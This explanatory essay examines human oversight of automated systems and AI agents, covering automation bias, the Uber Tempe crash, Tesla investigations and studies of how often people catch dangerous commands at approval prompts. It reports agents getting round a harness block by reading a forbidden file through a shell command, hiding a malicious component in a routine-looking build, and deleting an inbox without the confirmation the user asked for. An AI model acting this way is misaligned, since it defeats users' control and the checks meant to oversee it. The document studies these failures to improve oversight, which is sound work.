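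Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep the operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Test cases avoid part of this problem if the organisation adds them itself and tells reviewers afterwards which ones they were, because the planted errors then don't count against the system's own record.

### More automation, harder recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test whether these problems grow as a machine does more of the work. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a step, and when it moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action.

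In a meta-analysis, higher degrees of automation were associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). They were also associated with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine experiments), and with poorer awareness of the situation (−0.29). This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

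The contrast was sharpest in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, although the second figure must rest on very few experiments. If an employer wants a recruiter who can still decide when the software fails, this finding is a reason to prefer software that presents the evidence about a job applicant over software that recommends a rejection.

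Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that can't be deduced from experiments on simpler tasks. The evidence gives them some support, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students. The correlations are a reasonable guide to the direction of the risk, but not to how often operators at a particular plant will fail.

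### When it is reasonable not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection around 2000. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and the best way to do that is to check reliable things less often. Even an observer who did this perfectly would miss some failures while looking elsewhere. To prove complacency, a researcher therefore has to show that the person looked less often than an ideal observer would have, not just that they missed a failure.

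A simple formula (not Moray and Inagaki's own) shows when a check is worth making:

**p × d × L > k**

In this formula, p is the base rate, d is the chance of recognising an error, as before, L is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and k is the cost of the check, including the other work it displaces. Suppose that one output in 500 is wrong and each check takes two minutes. A reviewer who recognises every error will spend nearly 17 hours, on average, to find one. That time is well spent if the error could kill a patient, but not if the error would take only an hour to fix.

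The objection is valid against the 1993 experiment to the extent that the experiment relied on counts of detected failures, which do not show how often people should have looked. Skitka's commission errors are harder to excuse. The students had gauges and a map on the same screen and knew they were accurate, so they could check with a glance, though this meant looking away from a continuous steering task.

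Someone judging an oversight arrangement will see the same low d whether the reviewer is careless or sensibly busy, but the remedies differ. If reviewers are already dividing their attention well, telling them to concentrate will do little, and the organisation has to make checks easier or send fewer cases. Reviewers also bear k themselves, in time and missed targets, while L usually falls on a patient or a customer, so they may skip checks that are worth making for society.

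### Studies of AI advice

Recent medical studies have found automation bias, sometimes severe, in people using modern AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

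Experience therefore helped a good deal, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were errors, so this failure did not depend on errors being rare or on a long record of success. However, the researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures do not show how often radiologists go wrong with a real product.

Language models might make errors even harder to notice, because they present right and wrong answers in equally fluent prose. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, another 2026 review, argues that a coherent recommendation reduces the effort people put into thinking of an alternative, and so makes uncritical acceptance more likely. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used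 a language model for diagnosis. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent language adds to the bias.

Overriding a system that was right may do more damage in some fields than missing its errors. In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* cites a 2024 paper on medical imaging whose title describes underreliance as more harmful than overreliance. In the article's hypothetical example, an AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors manage 80%. A doctor who overrode the AI at every disagreement would bring accuracy back down to 80%. To improve on the AI, the doctor must fix more wrong diagnoses than they introduce, which is difficult when the doctor is less accurate than the AI. The article also reports that where AI exceeds human expertise, human involvement tends to make its decisions less accurate.

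### What to expect from each form of involvement

People who passively monitor a system should catch the smallest share of its errors, because nearly every effect described here applies to them. They wait for a rare and often brief signal, usually have other work, and must step in without practice. The share they catch should fall within the first half hour and again, over months, as the system improves. Crashes of supervised self-driving cars suggest that the danger also exists outside laboratories.

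An approval gate removes the problem of brief signals. But each request is also a recommendation to proceed, which encourages commission errors. Most requests are harmless, and the more harmless requests a gate sends, the less likely the person is to recognise the harmful one (the low-prevalence effect). A 2026 experiment on permission prompts addresses this concern. An approver is also unlikely to ask about dangerous actions if the system doesn't request approval for them.

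In exception handling, a good sorting rule raises the base rate of errors among the cases a person sees, which should help them catch a larger share of those errors. The risk moves to the cases the system does not pass on, where the absence of an alert encourages omission errors. People who see only hard cases may also become worse at judging ordinary ones, and they need time to understand a situation they have not been following.

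Teleoperators should be the least prone to complacency while they are in control, because they are doing the task themselves and get immediate feedback. They are weakest at the start, because a driver who takes control of a stranded vehicle after an hour of waiting has the same difficulty as Bainbridge's plant operator, who needed a quarter of an hour to get a feel for the process.

Auditors can pause the record, go back over it and take breaks, so the vigilance decrement should affect them less. But a random sample from a reliable system contains very few errors, and auditors will miss some of those. Errors are more common in cases drawn from complaints and incidents, as long as the people harmed know that something went wrong. Auditors who read the system's verdict before the evidence are also prone to automation bias, which an organisation can avoid with little effort by showing them the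 evidence first.

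## Watching a system that acts on its own

A person watching a system that acts without needing approval can prevent harm only if they notice a problem and still have time to act. Driving is useful for studying both conditions because cars and cameras record, to a fraction of a second, when a hazard appeared, where the driver was looking and when the driver reacted.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving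 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and withholds braking for one second | Looking down |
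| About 1 | Still withholding braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds but kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not project her path across the road. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator during that second.

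The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber's training included dummies that crossed in front of the car, and its rules required operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. She had the training, authority and working controls to intervene, but she was not watching the road.

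The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had reason to expect such distraction, even if putting on a television show before the drive is arguably a decision rather than a gradual lapse like complacency. In less than a year, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, although it rarely examined the camera footage it used to catch them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash.

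The board therefore also blamed the company for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had logged unusual events and could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. Uber had also set Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere.

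When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the camera only began to address the problem.

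### How many seconds a watcher has

Whether an attentive operator could have stopped the car is a matter of arithmetic. The time left for noticing, deciding and reaching the brake is

**t = (D − v²/2b) / v**

where D is the distance at which the hazard becomes visible, v is the speed and b is the deceleration under full braking. The term v²/2b is the distance the car needs to stop.

In Tempe, D was 243 feet, measured from the end of the curve, where a driver would normally have scanned the road ahead. Police tests found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity. From 44 mph it would have stopped in about 70 feet, leaving the driver 2.7 seconds to start braking. The NTSB gives a shorter time of 1.9 seconds from the same point, apparently by subtracting the full braking time from the time to impact, although a braking car takes longer to cover the distance.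 The board put the available time at two to four seconds to allow for a driver possibly seeing the woman earlier.

Speed changes this budget a great deal. The table applies the formula to the same 243 feet and the same brakes.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time left to notice and react |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 23 feet | 6.0 seconds |
| 44 mph | 70 feet | 2.7 seconds |
| 65 mph | 154 feet | 0.9 seconds |

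When Uber resumed its tests, it limited them to 25 mph, which more than doubled the time an operator would have had to react in the same situation.

The car's data include one real takeover to compare with these figures. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. One takeover is weak evidence, and she may have had no reason to hurry. But three seconds is longer than 2.7, and she had an alert. A driver without one must first notice the hazard. When the operator looked up before the crash, the car was roughly 60 feet from the woman and needed about 65 to stop, so even instant braking could only have softened the impact.

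Volvo simulated how its own systems would have responded if Uber had left them on. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for a driver who needs three seconds to react. The automatic brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. Without any help from the driver, they would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 simulations, which varied the woman's movements. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Still, when a hazard leaves only a second or two to react, automatic braking is a much better safeguard than a person watching.

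### Supervised driving on public roads

Uber's operator was a trained employee, but ordinary Tesla owners do similar work whenever they use Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), known as FSD. These driver assistance systems can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise them constantly.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), 211 of them involved a Tesla striking a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for less than two seconds in only eight. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators examined drivers' reactions,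 the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

So most of these drivers had time to act but failed to notice the hazard. In one fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

These figures cover only crashes, though, so they leave out drivers who saw a stopped truck and braked. They show how supervision fails, but not how often. NHTSA could not establish a reliable crash rate either, because Tesla does not learn of every crash. Nobody can calculate a catch rate for Autopilot drivers from this evidence.

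Tesla's cars checked whether drivers were engaged, and the drivers in these crashes had passed the checks. A driver can evidently pass such a check and still miss a hazard that has been in view for five seconds. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among manufacturers for combining a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with software that had few limits on its use. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering, and then switched its steering off. Competing systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards, which gives drivers more reason to stay involved.

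Stepping in can also go wrong. In another 55 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it while the car continued to control its own speed. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed within five seconds of this. Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the controls. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role.

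NHTSA's questions about FSD are more about whether drivers have enough time to intervene. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system warned the driver that its cameras were impaired only immediately before impact, or not at all. A driver can see that the sun is low or the air is dusty, but not how badly this affects the cameras. In a separate investigation, opened in October 2025, NHTSA described reports of FSD moving into an opposing lane with little notice or opportunity for the driver to intervene. If those reports are accurate, even careful drivers may sometimes have had too little time to react.

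In March 2026, NHTSA moved its visibility investigation to a more advanced stage to assess whether FSD alerts drivers early enough to respond (NHTSA, 2026). This stage covers 3.2 million cars and must come before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

The public has little data on how well drivers supervise FSD. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators criticised Tesla for counting a crash as an FSD crash only if the system was active at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD makes a dangerous move and the driver takes over but crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's count leaves out the crash, even though such crashes would show whether drivers get enough time to intervene. NHTSA also does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven. *Tesla Autopilot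 or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reports further deaths, based on partly redacted federal records.

### Watching an AI agent

Someone who watches a coding agent has the same two problems, but the time they have to react varies more. An agent may spend ten minutes reading files, when nothing can go badly wrong, and then delete a folder in less than a second. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them. It cites research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as assuming an agent would follow its plan.

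The largest study of how people supervise agents in practice is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It draws on Claude Code usage data from late 2025 and early 2026, when the program by default asked for approval of each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

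Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action and should ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since an agent gets more done when it spends less time waiting for approval. The Decoder, a technology news site, interpreted the same numbers less favourably and wrote that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

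The numbers don't show whether this is better supervision or less of it. The interruption rate leaves out harmful actions that nobody stopped, so it doesn't measure what share of them users catch. A user who once refused a bad command at the approval step may now let it start and then stop it. That adds an interruption but no protection, and it reduces protection if the command does damage before the user stops it. The averages also don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the same people who interrupt. Some experienced users may watch closely while others don't watch at all.

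Users often seem to interrupt an agent for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to sort the interruptions.

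A drop in interventions can also be hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have supervised less carefully, or the agent may have needed less supervision. To tell which, a researcher would need the catch rate, the share of the agent's errors that staff caught.

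The length of a turn affects how well anyone can watch it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a person can easily follow. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. Someone watching a 45-minute turn would be watching for more than half an hour, the point after which volunteers in Mackworth's clock test missed more signals.

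Claude Code also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to get approval or confirmation 11% of the time. This reduces the watcher's burden, but only for problems the agent recognises. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments. It also warns that its results may not carry over to other fields, because software is unusually easy to test and review before release.

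### What to put in front of the watcher

Agent products often show a live plan or a scrolling log of the tools the agent uses. Passi and Singh argue that builders tend to display what the system can easily produce, when they should start from what a person needs to notice. They call for transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning a few cues that reveal a serious problem while the user can still correct it.

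In one example from their fieldwork in the biology laboratory, an agent had to classify the leg movements of a walking fly as "stance", with the leg on the ground, or "swing", with the leg in the air. The lead researcher checked this by looking at a plot rather than reading the agent's log. The plot had one line for the left front leg and one for the right. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something has already gone wrong, and he can see this at a glance before the agent labels the data. A second plot showed the leg's speed, with a dotted line at the cutoff between stance and swing, so he could also see whether the cutoff suited the signal.

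A good plot helps people notice errors faster, but only the errors it shows. The one-frame shift described earlier would not stand out in these plots. The laboratory's team runs its agents on set tasks and examines the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. The case therefore shows how an expert can check work quickly, but it is not evidence of whether people catch more errors when they watch an agent live.

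A content moderation dashboard has a different limitation, because it might show only totals, such as how many posts an automated filter removed in the last hour, how many users appealed and how many appeals succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter removes 10,000 posts a day and an update makes it wrongly remove 200 more, all in one small language. The total rises by 2%, which looks like ordinary variation. Even if the person watching notices and switches the update off, the 200 posts stay down until somebody finds and restores them. Someone watching the totals can notice that a system has changed and protect later users, but they have to look at individual decisions to correct them.

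### When watching works

Monitoring is most useful when the process is slow compared with how quickly the person can react. At 25 mph, the operator in Tempe would have had six seconds to react. Designers can also slow a process at the point where it becomes dangerous. For example, an email agent could hold each message in the outbox for ten minutes so that a user who notices a mistake can withdraw it.

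A clear alarm helps because the person no longer has to find the problem unaided. It must sound early enough for the person to respond, and it must be right often enough that people keep responding. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms and ended up with an alert that sounded a fifth of a second before impact. An alarm that uses a separate sensor or program is safer, because one that depends on the system's own cameras or software can fail along with it, as FSD's warnings about poor visibility seem to have done.

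The person also needs a way to stop the system safely. A developer can halt a coding agent at almost any moment if it is working on a copy of the files, but halting it while it is moving a customer database may do more damage than letting it finish. The stop control must also be within reach. Summer Yue had to run to her computer to save her inbox. Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi that entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A passenger who sees a hazard therefore cannot steer or brake in the usual way.

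A person can still step in after many software agents have acted, because most of what the agents do can be reversed. Anthropic used Claude, which had a limited view of the systems involved, to estimate that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that estimate is roughly right, a person who notices a mistake a minute late can usually still repair it. For the few irreversible actions, the agent has to wait before acting so that the person can step in first.

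## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

An approval gate makes an AI agent wait, so the person does not have to spot a problem within seconds. It looks like the strongest form of oversight for an agent because no action behind the gate happens without the person's approval. In the chain q × d × a, q is 1 because every harmful action that the gate covers reaches the person in time, and anyone who recognises the harm can block it with a keystroke. Whether the gate stops a harmful action it covers therefore depends on d, the chance that the person recognises the harm.

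### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent has two parts, a language model and a program around it called the harness. The model cannot access files by itself, so it writes out a request, for example to change a file or run a command in the shell (a text interface for controlling a computer). According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), the harness checks the request against its rules, asks the user for approval if the rules require it, runs the action and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

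The harness pauses the agent for approval, so the model can't skip this step by forgetting an instruction. Summer Yue lacked this protection when her agent emptied her inbox, because her request to confirm first was only an instruction to the model. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*.

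Some harmful actions never trigger an approval prompt. Even in manual mode, Claude Code reads files in the user's working folder without asking, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found cases in which the harness blocked the agent from opening a file with its built-in reading tool, and the agent then opened it with a shell command.

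Other harmful actions look harmless in the approval prompt. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent asks to build a program that contains a malicious component. The user sees an ordinary build command and approves it, and the build then reads the user's private login key and changes their shell settings. An expert who studied every word of that prompt would probably approve it too, so d can be low even with perfect attention.

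### The study of 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people use these prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

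Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers approved and allowed six that testers stopped.

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed about the same. One would expect this pattern from *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them.

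The drop is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, though. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

### How users remove the gate

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. In March 2026 the figure was 93%, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, but a high approval rate alone isn't enough evidence of that. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which is better evidence of reflexive clicking on permission prompts, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

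Users' settings are better evidence, because they show people switching the prompts off. An *allow-rule* lets the harness run certain commands without prompting the user. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

A narrow allow-rule, such as one for a program that formats code, lets the agent do little without approval, but many rules are much broader. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. A rule allowing any Python command is nearly as broad as one allowing any shell command, because a Python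 program can delete files, send data to a stranger or start other programs. The agent can write such a program itself, and the harness will then run it without asking.

A developer who has approved the same harmless test command thirty times may reasonably want a rule that approves it automatically and ends the interruptions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer says that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the point of being faster. Wang and colleagues note that such permissions only widen, because nothing in the products narrows them once the task that justified them is over.

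Users can also turn off nearly all the prompts at once with Claude Code's bypass mode, in which the harness asks for approval only in a few cases, such as recognised commands to delete critical folders. A quarter of interactive sessions start in this mode. 62% of users have used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Each of these choices lowers q. Suppose dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, nobody stops any in the quarter of sessions that start in bypass mode, and users in all other sessions see every command and review it as well as the testers did. The prompts would then prevent about 10% of the harm (0.75 × 13.6%), and allow-rules would reduce that further. Anthropic evidently considers the broad allow-rules unsafe, because auto mode suspends them so that the classifier can check the commands they would have let through.

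### How much weight the study can bear

Anthropic published the experiment in the post announcing that auto mode would be the new default for most of its plans, and it had a commercial interest in that change. Others have had little evidence beyond this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relies on "the industry's own evidence" when it describes per-action oversight as already showing strain.

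The post does not list the dangerous commands or give the share of harmless commands that testers blocked. The second omission matters more, because if testers had blocked harmless commands at the same 13.6% rate as dangerous ones, their refusals would have had nothing to do with danger.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. If a command wiped the files in a supplied environment, the vendor would bear the damage, while a refusal might delay the job they were paid to do. In the formula for when a check is worth making (p × d × L > k), L was close to zero for them, so skipping the check was reasonable. Developers behave similarly. Several of those Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment, and 30.8% of their survey respondents are more careful at work than on personal projects. A developer whose agent is about to act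 on a live customer database would probably do better than 13.6%.

Other features of the study should have made the testers' job easier. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas the build command described earlier looks routine. Nobody has measured the net effect of these influences in ordinary work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

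This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual mode for "sensitive work", where a mistake is more likely to be serious, so the manual sessions may have been more dangerous to begin with. The safety systems may also have flagged some auto mode sessions for attempts that the classifier then blocked, which would lower the share of flagged auto mode sessions with actual harm. The 6.3% figure covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions.

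Anthropic does not treat 13.6% as the limit of what people can do. Its March post called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The experiment measures typical reviewers under frequent prompts, so its result may not apply to a motivated expert who reads each one.

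### Tests by other researchers

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment since August. Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it had largely defeated attacks that use planted instructions.

Three other tests from 2026 are similar enough to compare. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. One group had to approve all 18 of the assistant's actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested several prompt designs,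 including one with only a short description of the action. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reported about 409,000 decisions by players of a browser game.

| Test | People | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests stopped | Good requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
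| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-programmers | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Wauters | Players in over 40,000 games | About 34% | About 66% | No overall figure |

People did much better in the other three tests, probably for at least two reasons. Bad requests were common, and research on rare targets has found that people are more likely to recognise targets they see often. Reviewing was also their only task, whereas Anthropic's testers had code to produce. People in the 1993 flight simulation also caught failures well when they only had to monitor. A developer at work is closer to Anthropic's testers in both respects, and sees dangerous requests even less often than they did.

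Wauters's players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. People who seek out a game about agent security probably know more about it than average. Still, a gap that wide suggests that many testers could have recognised the danger if they had read the command.

Players who had been warned in advance had trouble with less obvious threats. They approved the most commonly missed command 64.7% of the time. The command ran a script with a harmless name, but the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server.

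Vigilant players in the game sometimes blocked safe commands too. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players refused a routine deletion of old build files 45% of the time.

Yan's figure needs a different caution, because an action can exceed the user's request without being harmful. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call many people would welcome. The participants blocked about 68% of the other actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

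Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so warning users about incidents looks like a poor remedy.

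In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and about a third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents were probably less careful than these answers suggest. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited time as long as dangerous requests look like one of these.

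### Security warnings and consent dialogs

Computer security researchers encountered the same problem long before AI agents existed. In the work that Hossain and colleagues review, Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people almost automatically accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. Other studies found that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call *habituation*.

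An agent's prompts have most of the features that wear down users' attention. They look alike, and they stand between the user and a result the user wants. They also appear far more often. An app shows its installation screen once, while Wang and colleagues estimate that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts. A browser warning at least indicates that something about the website is unusual, but an agent's permission prompt appears for routine tests and disastrous actions alike, so it barely helps the user tell them apart.

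Another, newer difficulty is that the information someone needs to judge an agent's request may be in a file the agent changed several steps earlier. In that case, reading the approval prompt carefully won't reveal it.

Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of browser warnings depends strongly on their design. The low catch rates are therefore evidence against frequent prompts that show only a command, but much weaker evidence against asking a person for approval in general.

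### What frequent prompts achieve

A prompt before every action lets a careful person refuse, and some people do. The 143 testers who stopped the command would have prevented damage on a real machine. For everyone else, the prompt mainly produces a record that the user agreed. It does not make the user responsible in Sterz and colleagues' sense if they saw only a harmless-looking build command.

Users cannot tell from their own experience how well the approval step protects them. Yan also tested having people set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant put to them. They let through more of these actions than the people who had to approve everything, yet felt no less in control.

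More human involvement is not enough by itself. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operate a web browser under four different arrangements. The arrangement affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than it affected whether they corrected one they could see.

The time this protection takes is easy to underestimate because each prompt takes only seconds to answer. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented rate) and that people stop 13.6% of those. They would have to answer about 7,350 prompts for each dangerous command they stop. At five seconds per prompt, that takes about ten hours. If the catch rate falls to 5%, it takes 20,000 prompts and nearly 28 hours.

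Reducing the number of prompts would improve this ratio more than greater effort would. If the harness could drop 19 in every 20 requests while keeping every dangerous one, one in 50 of the remaining prompts would be dangerous. Even if people were no more attentive than the testers, they would then stop one dangerous command for about every 370 prompts they answered. With fewer prompts, they would probably be more attentive.

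## Making an approval step that people can use

Cutting the number of approval prompts helps only if the remaining ones concern the right decisions and contain the information a person needs to make them. A designer has to choose what to ask about, what to show, how often to ask and what to leave to rules or software.

### What to ask about

In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. One likely reason is that a plan describes the work in terms close to the user's own request, while a permission request may show only a shell command. A plan also arrives before the agent has done much work, so users can change it without discarding much, and it comes once per task rather than dozens of times.

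A user may reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different software library, or because reading it reminded them of a requirement they forgot to mention. People who ask for a plan have also often chosen to review one, perhaps because the task is difficult. The gap therefore doesn't mean that people catch 13 times as many dangerous actions in plans. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, so although the 39% is good evidence that people influence plans, it is weak evidence that they prevent harm.

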